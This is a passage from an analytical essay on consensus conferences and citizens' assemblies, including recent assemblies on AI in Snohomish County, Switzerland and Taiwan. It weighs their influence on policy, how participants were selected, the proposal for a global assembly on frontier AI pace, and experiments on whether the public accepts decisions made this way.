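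Parts of the sociologist's testimony appeared in the report almost word for word. This can be a sign of capture, but the economists had every opportunity to answer her, so persuasion seems more likely. Nobody outside the panel can be sure, because the drafting sessions were closed and left no record.

The organisers may have had more influence than any witness. They began their introductory material with the assumption that environmental economics would become more important. Blok thinks this helps explain why the panel answered "yes, but", since rejecting the method outright would have looked naive. By contrast, Klüver (2025), a former director of the Board, says in *The Consensus Conference* that the citizens control every phase, including the framing of the topic. The panel did write its own questions, but only after reading the Board's introduction, and it chose its witnesses from the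 committee's list.

A brief for an AI panel could have the same effect. If it begins by saying that AI agents will soon do most people's shopping, the members will probably discuss how the agents should behave rather than whether shops should have to accept them. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, which compares two conferences held in 1998, also concludes that the initial framing largely determines how democratic the exercise is. An organiser could reduce the problem by having a supporter and an opponent of the technology each write an introduction.

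### The laws credited to conferences

The case for the conferences' influence rests largely on three decisions from the early years. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, quote an account in which conferences in the late 1980s influenced parliament to:

- limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance
- exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme
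- prohibit the irradiation of all food except dry spices.

The subjects and dates of the Danish Board of Technology's conferences are consistent with an influence on law. The Board held one on gene technology in 1987 and two in 1989, on the human genome and on food irradiation. The Board itself cites the restriction on gene testing as an example of its influence.

Goodin and Dryzek warn that nobody can prove a conference was decisive, because the government might have adopted the same policy anyway. Biotechnology was already controversial in Denmark in the 1980s, and public unease could have made both the panels and the politicians cautious. Better evidence would be a party announcing its position before a conference, changing it afterwards and citing the report as the reason.

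Horst and Irwin are more sceptical. They find it very hard to identify any recommendation that went directly into Danish policy, although they accept that the Board had wider influence. The disagreement is partly about what counts as influence, since a report can help a law's supporters without supplying its text. Hendriks's account falls between these views. Members of parliament had no duty to consider the panels' recommendations, but the Board was in regular contact with them and their committees. Some conferences led to new or amended laws, and others had little or no effect on policy.

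For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that public participation should support, not replace, elected institutions' assessment of technology, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. Surveys of this kind can show whether politicians noticed a report, but they are weaker evidence that it changed a vote, because few politicians want to admit that they ignored the public.

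Hendriks reports that evaluations in several countries suggest conferences affected how officials, experts and other members of the policy elite saw lay people and public deliberation, but rarely changed their policy preferences. In 2003 some of the economists complained that the citizens "would not listen", while the organiser thought the panel had lost respect for the economists because they did not listen to its concerns. The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the report. A panel is therefore more likely to influence a decision by helping politicians who already agree with it, or by persuading undecided ones, than by converting its opponents.

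### Influence without a law

Goodin and Dryzek describe other ways a mini-public can have an effect. It can inform public debate, test whether a proposal would be acceptable, make a decision more legitimate, or help people keep watch on officials. It rarely has a formal share in the decision.

Companies may respond to a panel even when parliament does not. In 1992 a Danish panel objected to designing animals to suit the harsh conditions of existing farms but approved of genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology company, then reconsidered its research strategy and favoured work that the public was more likely to accept, such as using animals to produce drugs for serious illnesses. The company could act on the panel's report because the report distinguished between two uses of the same technology. An AI company could similarly act on a report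 that accepted chatbots as study aids but objected to chatbots that pose as friends.

At an Australian conference in 1999, a representative of Monsanto, which sold genetically modified crops, treated the event as public relations and talked down to the panel. The members were so hostile in response that he had moved from his reserved seat to the balcony by the time they presented their report. They recommended caution but no ban, and Monsanto changed how it communicated with the public. This was a weaker response than Novo Nordisk's, because changing a communications strategy is much easier than changing a product.

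A panel can also get officials out of a deadlock. In Leicester, England, a petition against a plan to move services out of one of the city's three hospitals gathered 150,000 signatures. A citizens' jury spent four days on the dispute in March 2000. It agreed with the health authority that one hospital should specialise in planned care, but chose a different hospital from the one the authority had proposed. The authority accepted the change, and one of its administrators said it would not have got through without the jury. But the protesters had won the point they cared about most, so the case provides little evidence on whether a jury can help people accept losing.

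### Three countries, one design

Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They looked at who set up each one, how legitimate people thought it was, and how it affected policy and public debate. The three countries followed similar procedures but put them to different political uses.

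| Country | How the state treats outside groups | What the conference was for |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Actively includes them | Integrating citizens' views into policymaking |
| France | Largely excludes them | Helping officials manage the issue |
| United States | Lets them in if they organise themselves | Giving advocates material for their campaigns |

The Danish Board of Technology already had a working relationship with parliament, and people expected politicians and parties to respond to a report, so lawmakers had a reason to read it. In France a parliamentary office ran the conference, but the political system usually leaves technical decisions to officials and engineers. A link to parliament was evidently not enough by itself. In the United States, supporters had to take the findings to anyone who might listen.

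Organisers of a later Boston conference on measuring chemicals in people's bodies had the same difficulty. In *A New Spin on Research Translation*, they say they presented the panel's recommendations to federal and state agencies but would probably have had more influence with a formal link like the Danish one. Their conference cost about $75,000, mostly for facilitation, staff and payments to the panel.

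Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the political system from other differences, such as the timing of each conference and the strength of the local farm lobby. But the comparison fits Hendriks's broader finding that there was little evidence of substantial effects on policy outside Denmark, and that some reports arrived after the government had already decided. Dryzek writes in the PATH Conference's *Proceedings of Conference* (2006) that mini-publics need supporting structures in government and public life, and that each type of political system will need different ones.

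### Small panels and powerful outsiders

Fourteen people are too few to represent a country statistically. A view held by one person in twenty would be missing from about half of randomly chosen panels of that size. The Board also chose from volunteers, who may be more curious or confident than their neighbours. Klüver accepts that the aim is diversity, not representativeness. That is reasonable if the panel's job is to find good questions and arguments, but politicians should not treat its report as a measure of public opinion.

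Outsiders who dislike the conclusions can object that the panel is too small. Hendriks studied cases of lay deliberation and interviewed more than 70 people involved in policymaking. Some doubted that lay people could understand the material or speak for the public. Others objected to being witnesses, because the role limited their control over the debate. Interest groups took part more willingly when they wanted a public platform, and a few businesses valued the feedback from consumers.

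The stakeholders who do appear are not equally effective. Health Canada's guide cites an evaluation of a Danish panel at which public-interest advocates seemed insufficiently assertive. Lay members of a Calgary panel complained that commercial interests had distorted their recommendations. Paying for inexperienced advocates' preparation might help them be more assertive, and publishing the panel's own text unedited would help prevent distortion.

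Lobbyists kept out of the drafting room may instead lobby whoever receives the report. When the government of New South Wales, in Australia, paid for a citizens' jury on deposits for drink containers, the beverage industry reportedly got the premier, Bob Carr, to promise that no law would follow, whatever the jury recommended. A convenor can make such a deal more embarrassing by getting the sponsor to promise publicly, before the panel meets, to answer each recommendation with reasons.

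### The end of the public Board

In 2002 the new Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked expert committees as "arbiters of taste" who threatened free popular debate. His government listed the Board for closure, even though the Board was known for giving ordinary people a say over experts. The Board survived with less money. Its 2005 conference was part of a European project, and the Board had no plans for another when Horst and Irwin were writing.

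In late 2011 the parties agreed to abolish the Board in the 2012 budget. EPTA (2011), a network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology, protested in an open letter that Denmark was giving up a leading role in the field. In the Danish research ministry's *Svar på L 79* (2012), the research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee that every party had backed the closure to free money for research, and that it was no criticism of the Board's work. A private foundation took over on 20 June 2012, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. It had to compete for contracts and received no dedicated state funding, though two members of parliament joined its council for the first two years.

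Østergaard's explanation may well be sincere, but it suggests that no party valued the Board's advice enough to keep paying for it. Perko's criteria for judging consensus conferences include institutional commitment and resources, as well as the fairness and quality of the discussion. The Danish record supports judging institutional support separately from the discussion, because people can stop listening to a well-run panel for reasons unrelated to its work.

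### Using the format for AI rules

An organiser could copy most of the procedure anywhere. Lay people can write questions about AI, cross-examine a developer and its critics together, and draft their conclusions without either in the room. The 2003 conference suggests that they could handle the technical material, since it covered discount rates, which are hardly easier to grasp than many disputes about AI. Confidential information would be a bigger obstacle, because a panel can question a company's witness about safety tests but cannot check the answers unless the company hands over the results.

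The link to lawmakers is much harder to copy. The Board had regular contact with parliament, and Horst and Irwin trace its authority to a Danish tradition, dating from the nineteenth century, of treating ordinary people's practical knowledge as essential to the common good. They doubt that other countries can import the conference without that setting. An AI company has no equivalent tradition, and its executives can ignore a report without facing voters. The company could partly make up for this by publishing its reply to each recommendation and letting the panel reconvene a year later to judge what it had done.

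The decisions credited to Danish conferences set broad limits, such as keeping genetic screening out of hiring, and the conferences took place while politicians were still deciding what to allow. Organisers need six to eighteen months to prepare a conference, whereas Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. The format is therefore better suited to questions that will outlast several generations of models, such as whether an employer may use AI to infer a worker's health, than to the exact wording of a chatbot's rules for the next election.

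## Citizens' assemblies, including those on AI

A citizens' assembly, unlike a Danish panel, usually votes on each proposal. Outsiders can therefore see how many members disagreed, and whether a proposal was weakened inside the assembly or after it reached the government. Assemblies in British Columbia, Ireland and France provide examples of both, though none dealt with AI.

### British Columbia

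In 2004 the government of British Columbia, Canada, asked 160 residents whether the province should change how it elects its legislature. Officials drew one man and one woman by lot from each of 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. Serving politicians could not join. The members spent several weekends studying electoral systems, held 50 public hearings and deliberated through the autumn.

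The assembly's members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, over a system mixing local seats with party lists. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote to the public.

The assembly had already softened its proposal by allowing some districts in the sparsely populated north to have only two seats, which kept them from becoming enormous, while cities could have up to seven. In a district with n seats, a candidate is certain to win with just over 1/(n + 1) of the votes. That is about 33% with two seats and 12.5% with seven, so small parties would have gained much less in the north.

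The government had promised a referendum, but it required the proposal to win 60% of all votes and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the votes, so the old system stayed in force. There are respectable reasons for requiring more than a bare majority to change an electoral system, but politicians elected under the old system had set the thresholds for replacing it, and the proposal would have passed under simple majority rule. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

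### Ireland

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. It heard doctors, lawyers, women who had faced the decision, and 17 organisations, including campaigners on both sides. Members voted by secret ballot, separately on each ground for abortion. In these votes, 87% opposed keeping the constitutional provision as it stood, and 64% supported allowing abortion without a stated reason, mostly within a time limit.

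A parliamentary committee then diluted the assembly's proposals. It accepted abortion without a stated reason up to 12 weeks. But it rejected separate grounds for social or economic reasons, which 72% of the assembly had supported, and for serious but non-fatal foetal conditions, which 80% had supported. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate. Diluting the proposals may have made the referendum easier to win.

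Dilution turned out worse in the next case. In 2021, another assembly of 99 citizens, on gender equality, recommended that Ireland replace a constitutional passage about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The government's version covered only care within families and said that the state "shall strive" to support it. Some disability campaigners opposed this wording as too weak. Other people objected to losing the reference to mothers, or found the accompanying family amendment, which referred to "durable relationships", unclear. In March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected the care amendment and 67.7% rejected the family amendment.

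The government had softened the duty and still lost the vote, though a firmer duty might have lost too. The result is poor evidence about the assembly's own proposal, because the public did not vote on it.

### France

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel taxes. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot looked for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that, "without filter", he would put their proposals to parliament or a referendum, or turn them directly into regulations.

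The members themselves rejected the most drastic proposal, to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28, with 65% voting against it in the final vote. They adopted 149 others, but asked for a referendum only on constitutional changes and a new crime of "ecocide". In *Politics Without Politicians*, a DemocracyNext interview, Hélène Landemore explains that they feared the wider public would vote against their proposals. She says polls showed support for 13 of the 14 main ones. The members so misjudged their fellow citizens that they gave up their best protection against politicians, though support in a poll might not have survived a referendum campaign.

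Macron accepted 146 of the convention's 149 proposals, refusing a 4% levy on dividends, a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. His government then weakened many of the proposals he had accepted. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train made the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

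### Which proposals authorities adopt

The OECD's database is the widest source on what happens to assemblies' recommendations. It now holds almost 800 cases of bodies chosen by lot, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*. The OECD had collected 289 cases for its 2020 report, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, but had information on implementation for only 55. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these, all of them in 36% and none in 11%.

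These figures probably overstate the assemblies' influence, because a government is more likely to keep track of a report it has adopted than one it has shelved. They also give every recommendation equal weight, so a government that accepts 146 of 149 proposals scores 98%, even if the three it rejects are the only ones that would have required it to give something up.

In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues tracked what happened to 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. Most of these processes were not citizens' assemblies. Authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely to do so if it had strong support in the municipality. Proposals from well-run processes were also more likely to be carried out, but the features of the proposal mattered more.

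An assembly can raise its adoption rate by recommending inexpensive measures that officials already plan to take. When an AI company or government department sponsors an assembly, a more informative measure would be the adoption rate among proposals the sponsor had opposed beforehand.

### Who accepts the invitation

Nearly everyone invited to a citizens' assembly declines or doesn't answer. British Columbia sent out about 23,000 letters, and about 1,700 people expressed interest. Organisers of an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that 734 filled in the questionnaire, 177 of these (2.5% of those invited) were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part.

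Organisers correct for the skew among volunteers with a weighted lottery, which gives people from scarce groups a better chance of selection. In Switzerland, 49.2% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and the lottery reduced the share to 37.5%. It was less effective at correcting the political skew. People who placed themselves well to the right made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly (three of the 37 members who gave their position).

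A lottery cannot correct for a trait that the organisers don't balance the assembly on. Suppose half the people at every age and education level are AI enthusiasts and half are sceptics, but enthusiasts are twice as likely to volunteer. An assembly of 40 would contain about 27 enthusiasts and 13 sceptics, even if the organisers balanced it carefully on age and education. If enthusiasts were four times as likely to volunteer, they would have 32 seats, enough to pass any proposal under an 80% rule.

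The Swiss questionnaire asked people how they felt about AI (37% were positive and 31% negative), but the organisers balanced the assembly on other traits. They could also have balanced it on attitudes to AI, as the British parliament's 2020 climate assembly did with how worried its members were about climate change.

It is not certain whether sceptics of AI stay away. Some clearly attend because they are sceptics, such as a school behavioural specialist who joined an assembly in Washington State because she was "very against AI". People who feel they know too little may be more likely to stay away than sceptics, and the Swiss organisers suspected this was why their response rate was low. People who distrust the sponsor may also see little point in attending, and selecting participants for a balance of opinions about AI would not bring them in.

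Self-selection is often a worse problem in open consultations than in citizens' assemblies. California opened its 2026 consultation on AI to every resident, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). People volunteer for both kinds of process, but only an assembly then uses a lottery to correct for who volunteered.

### Snohomish County

The best-documented vote on AI took place in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. In 2025 journalists revealed that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The county council passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how Civic Genius, the organiser, sent 15,000 letters and drew a representative sample from those who replied.

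KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account. Members met for three weekends in the spring and received $500 each and free childcare. They included a software engineer who used AI every day and people who wanted the county to use none. Many were surprised by how much AI the county already had, including licence-plate cameras and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

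A recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and the assembly passed 35 of more than 50, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The members wanted, among other things, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's systems. The report also included proposals with between 50% and 80% support, under the weaker label "broad support".

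The closest result was on a proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It got 79% support. The organisers count 40 members at the start, and KNKX counts 29. If all 29 voted, 79% means 23 votes, one short of the 24 required, so six people kept the proposal off the main list. One opponent of AI said the difficulty was that members could not justify making an employer pay for both the new system and all the staff whose work it did.

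Members also argued about how much error to allow. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit nearer 5%. Some members wanted to ban AI in emails and others wanted only to require disclosure, and the assembly settled on disclosure. This compromise still helps opponents of AI, because residents who are told that AI was used can ask for a human reply.

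The organisers' control of the agenda was more questionable. When members raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the county's own use of AI. Several members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print these in an appendix. Civic Genius explained that it had to focus on what the county directly controls. Yet in late June the county council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). There is no evidence that the appendix influenced this decision, but the council evidently had power over a subject that the facilitators had treated as off-topic.

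Members heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but nobody who worked for the county. One of the council's sponsors had suggested sending someone from the IT department, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. County staff, who would have to follow the rules, therefore had no chance to explain which ones would be hard to follow.

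The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026. The council had promised beforehand to respond. It recognised the assembly's work, and council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. These commitments are much weaker than the promise of a referendum in British Columbia.

### Switzerland and Belgium

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The 40 members chose five issues, worked on them in groups, and then debated, edited and voted on the final wording. They produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with good practice, and a task force on cybercrime.

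The proposal most likely to meet organised resistance would tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses. But the final report gives no vote counts, so lawmakers can't tell whether the proposal passed by 38 to 2 or by 21 to 19. None of the named speakers would have to pay the tax. They were an EPFL professor, members of parliament from the Centre and Green parties, and a representative of CH++, a group that promotes technological competence in Swiss public life.

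One proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop. EPFL organised the assembly and supplied its main expert, so a proposal that the state fund EPFL suggests capture. However, members may have arrived with this preference, since 57% of respondents to the survey before the assembly trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, although people who had been skilfully steered would give a high rating too. The proposal would have been more convincing with a second university as host or a critic of public AI spending among the speakers.

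EPFL organised the assembly on its own initiative, so no public authority was obliged to respond to it. The report describes the proposals as material for later political debate.

During its presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government brought together 60 people chosen by lot for three weekends between February and April 2024 and asked them what the EU should do about AI in the years ahead. Negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act, the most important AI rule of the period, the previous December, and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March, while the panel was still meeting. The panel could offer a view of the EU's future priorities but had no chance to change the Act.

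### Taiwan

In 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using deepfakes of well-known people in online advertisements, and the government held an assembly before it legislated. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to deliberate online, in 44 groups of about ten. Software showed transcripts, limited interruptions and prompted quiet members to speak.

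A group could put forward an idea only if every member could live with it, so, as Tang points out, the most drastic proposals never left their groups. Each member could veto an idea in their own group but not in the others. Splitting a large assembly this way therefore filters out divisive ideas without letting one person block everybody else. Suppose 20% of people would refuse to accept a certain proposal. A random group of ten has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing none of them, so the proposal could still emerge from four or five of the 44 groups. If 40% would refuse, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the proposal would probably emerge from none.

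A language model combined the groups' ideas into one package. According to Tang, 85% of the assembly agreed with the package, the other 15% could accept it, and parties across the legislature supported it. Tang also says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. In July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that fines large platforms if they don't verify their advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements quickly.

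This is the strongest record of any assembly on AI, but the figures come from the minister responsible. There is also no comparison to show how much of the fall was due to the law, let alone to the assembly. Taiwan may have had an easy subject, since hardly anyone defends fraud. The platforms did have something to lose, but they had no veto because the members came from the general public.

### Whether the proposals could serve as rules

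A usable rule has to specify who must do what, how someone will check that they did it, and what happens if they didn't. Most of the proposals on AI specify only some of these things.

| Proposal | What it settles | What a drafter must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use in emails to residents (Snohomish) | Who must act, and when | Whether translation or spelling correction counts |
| Stop using systems above an error limit (Snohomish, disputed) | A test and a consequence | What counts as an error, and whether one limit suits every system |
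| Tax providers that cause lasting job losses (Switzerland) | Who pays | The rate, and how to show that AI caused the losses |
| Create a label for human work (Switzerland) | What the label certifies | How anyone could prove that a person made something |

The Snohomish proposals are closer to rules, probably because the county asked about its own conduct. The proposal on disclosure in emails could go into a staff handbook almost unchanged. The error limit is precise but perhaps unwise, because the same error rate can do more harm in some uses than in others. If licence-plate cameras read 10,000 plates a day, a 5% limit would permit 500 misreadings a day and a 15% limit 1,500, any of which might lead the police to stop the wrong driver. A translation tool with the same error rate might do little harm if staff checked its translations.

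The Swiss proposals mostly call for rules to be written later, but they do make some choices. For example, members decided to label human work instead of AI output, which would put the burden of proof on artists rather than AI companies.

Lay members can get help with legal drafting. At the French climate convention, a committee of lawyers helped members put their proposals into legal form. An organiser could also ask the staff who would apply a rule to test it on a few cases and return it to the members with a list of problems. Snohomish County kept its staff away, so it could not do this.

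### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed publicly that development of the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI, might need to slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies cannot simply slow down, because each fears that a rival will carry on. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

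Their argument depends on the problem resembling a stag hunt, a situation named after an example by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects others to leave will go after a hare.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all the others will too. If there are five companies and each is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the rest, the chance that the other four all do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so each company should race. If inspections raise each company's reliability to 95%, the chance rises to about 81%, and each should slow down. A small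 gain in trust can therefore change every company's best choice without anyone forcing them.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need verification and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who are hired by those companies and apply the companies' own definitions of danger.

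The weak point in Landemore and Tang's argument is the assumption that everyone prefers a shared slowdown. If racing while the others hold back were worth more than the shared slowdown, a company or country would do best to race even if it were certain that the others would keep their word, so having a witness to the promises would not help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang think is the wrong description. But it fits President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" rather well (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

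It is also unclear why a suspicious government would trust the assembly. Its members could not inspect a model themselves, so they would rely on the same evaluators. Each side could also dismiss the result if China controlled the selection of Chinese members or believed that American organisations had written the briefing. The assembly would probably be better at judging how much risk is acceptable than at establishing what companies are doing.

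Public opinion gives the proposal some support. In the five American polls that Hendrix compared, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But such results don't settle how much it should slow down, or what people would give up in exchange. An assembly could work on those questions.

### Values, speed and enforcement

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks and argues for a narrower role for assemblies. They are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials should act at once, but within limits that an assembly could help set beforehand.

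This division is sensible, though many rules mix the two kinds of question. For example, a rule for police cameras may involve both deciding how many wrong stops a county should tolerate, which is a question of values, and measuring the cameras' error rate, which is technical. Members who set the limit without understanding the measurement might choose a meaningless number, so they need enough expert help to know what they are choosing.

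Some defenders would give assemblies more technical work. They can point to British Columbia, where ordinary people mastered electoral systems, and to a French assembly on end-of-life care, whose 185 members, Landemore writes in Democracy Journal, worked hard to learn the medical details. Lay members may also ask questions that specialists overlook. A company founder who addressed the Snohomish assembly told Mehr Demokratie, in *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, that members asked what happens to their data if a supplier is sold, the kind of question he seldom heard in government technology circles. DemocracyNext argues that the main questions about AI are political anyway, so experts, politicians and technology companies should not answer them alone.

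Speed is a more serious problem. About a year passed between the Snohomish council's resolution and the final report, and the French climate law came 14 months after the convention adopted its proposals. DemocracyNext replies that slowing decisions a little may help by leaving time to consider safety. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* contends that an existing panel can reconvene quickly and proposes parallel juries for different subjects. A standing panel would save the months spent recruiting members and teaching them the basics, but its members would gradually become insiders known to lobbyists, so they would need to be replaced regularly.

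In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes working at three speeds. AI systems would first consult people around the world and produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then deliberate with one another online, and later national assemblies and a global assembly could amend or replace the draft. She admits that the early version would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The quick draft could also become the fallback, because companies might build on it for two years and then argue that the final assembly's changes would cost too much.

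Enforcement is harder still. Landemore compares the eventual document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against those who violate it. She would also penalise countries and companies that refuse to take part, for example by excluding them from joint safety research and favourable access to chips. But the countries and companies best able to impose those penalties are the ones the document is meant to restrain. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. A company that slowed down on a global assembly's advice could therefore be punished at home. Snohomish County's council, by contrast, can enforce disclosure in its own offices with a single vote.

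## Whether the wider public accepts rules made this way

Only a few dozen people took part in the Snohomish assembly. If the council turns their recommendations into law, nearly everyone subject to it will know of the assembly only through the news, if at all. Political scientists study how such outsiders react by writing their own news reports and showing them to people.

### Why the losers are the test

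In a survey experiment on legitimacy, people read a short account of a decision, then rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the outcome. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the account, which might differ, for example, in who made the decision. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference between their ratings should come from the change in the account.

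Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, funded by higher taxes. Each person then read one of six accounts of how the country settled the question. A mini-public either played no part, recommended what the respondent wanted or recommended the opposite. Parliament or a referendum then made the final decision, which always went against the respondent.

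People who get what they want from a decision usually accept it, whatever the procedure. Losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted something else, is harder to win.

Involving a mini-public raised the Irish losers' fairness rating by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their willingness to accept the decision by 0.36 points. These effects are fairly small, at 27% and 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). A referendum had much larger effects, of 1.47 and 1.15 points. The average fairness rating was about 4.7 when parliament decided alone and 6.9 when a referendum confirmed a mini-public's recommendation. An AI company can convene a mini-public far more easily than it can hold a referendum, so the option with the smaller effect is mostly the one available to it.

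### When the authorities ignore the advice

In Ireland the benefit came mainly from mini-publics whose advice prevailed. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that ignoring the advice could do harm. They showed 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, mock newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, a mini-public of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a mini-public.

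The two studies used scales of different lengths, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the full scale. Each change is relative to a decision made without a mini-public.

| What happened to the advice | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: followed | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Ireland: overruled | +4.5 | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Belgium: followed | +10.7 | +7.5 |
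| Belgium: ignored | −10.7 | −8.8 |

Ignoring the Belgian panel also lowered trust in the government slightly. Even adopting one of the two measures seemed to be received worse than never consulting a panel, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that result as exploratory. The result is awkward for AI companies, since OpenAI adopted only some of the changes that came out of its 2025 exercise. The experiment did not vary whether the government gave reasons, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have undone these effects.

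Psychologists call this a frustration effect, because asking people for advice raises their hopes and they are disappointed when it is ignored. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an earlier experiment in which one person divided $20 and always kept $17. The divider seemed less fair to people who had been allowed to speak beforehand than to people who had not.

It isn't clear why the Irish respondents showed no such backlash, but the study's design may explain it. The decision always went against them, so a mini-public that was overruled had always agreed with them, which may have been some comfort, and one whose advice was followed had always disagreed. The Irish study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of following advice from the effect of hearing that a group of citizens disagreed with you. The Belgian study avoids this problem because its measures were random. In Ireland, it made no clear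 difference whether politicians or voters overruled the mini-public.

### Getting one's way

Procedure may still matter much less than the outcome. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) ran 28 experiments in Sweden that varied both the procedure and "outcome favourability", their term for how well a decision matches a person's wishes.

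In one experiment, 312 bus and train travellers at Gothenburg's central station imagined a decision on banning religious symbols in schools. On a scale from 0 to 1, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, while letting citizens vote instead of leaving the matter to officials raised it by 0.097. Part of the first effect came through perceptions of fairness. Winning raised perceived fairness by 0.196, and each full point of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance:

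- through fairness: 0.196 × 0.378 ≈ 0.074
- directly: 0.323
- in total: 0.397

People judge a process partly by whether it gave them what they wanted, so a company that surveys satisfied users about how it makes rules will learn little about the process.

The last of the 28 experiments tested this on a national sample of 1,001 Swedes, using an ongoing controversy over local bans on begging. Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.42. Holding a referendum instead of letting the council decide raised it by 0.02, which could be due to chance.

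Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, partly from the same data. They argued that a participatory process should be compared with the usual one, in which elected representatives decide, rather than with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In all twelve Dutch and Swedish experiments, which involved 5,352 people in total, respondents rated the participatory process as fairer, even when they disliked the outcome.

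Only the three Dutch experiments involved a mini-public, a forum of 40 residents whose choice the municipality carried out. According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, the mini-public's effect on perceived fairness, again measured on a scale from 0 to 1, varied a good deal.

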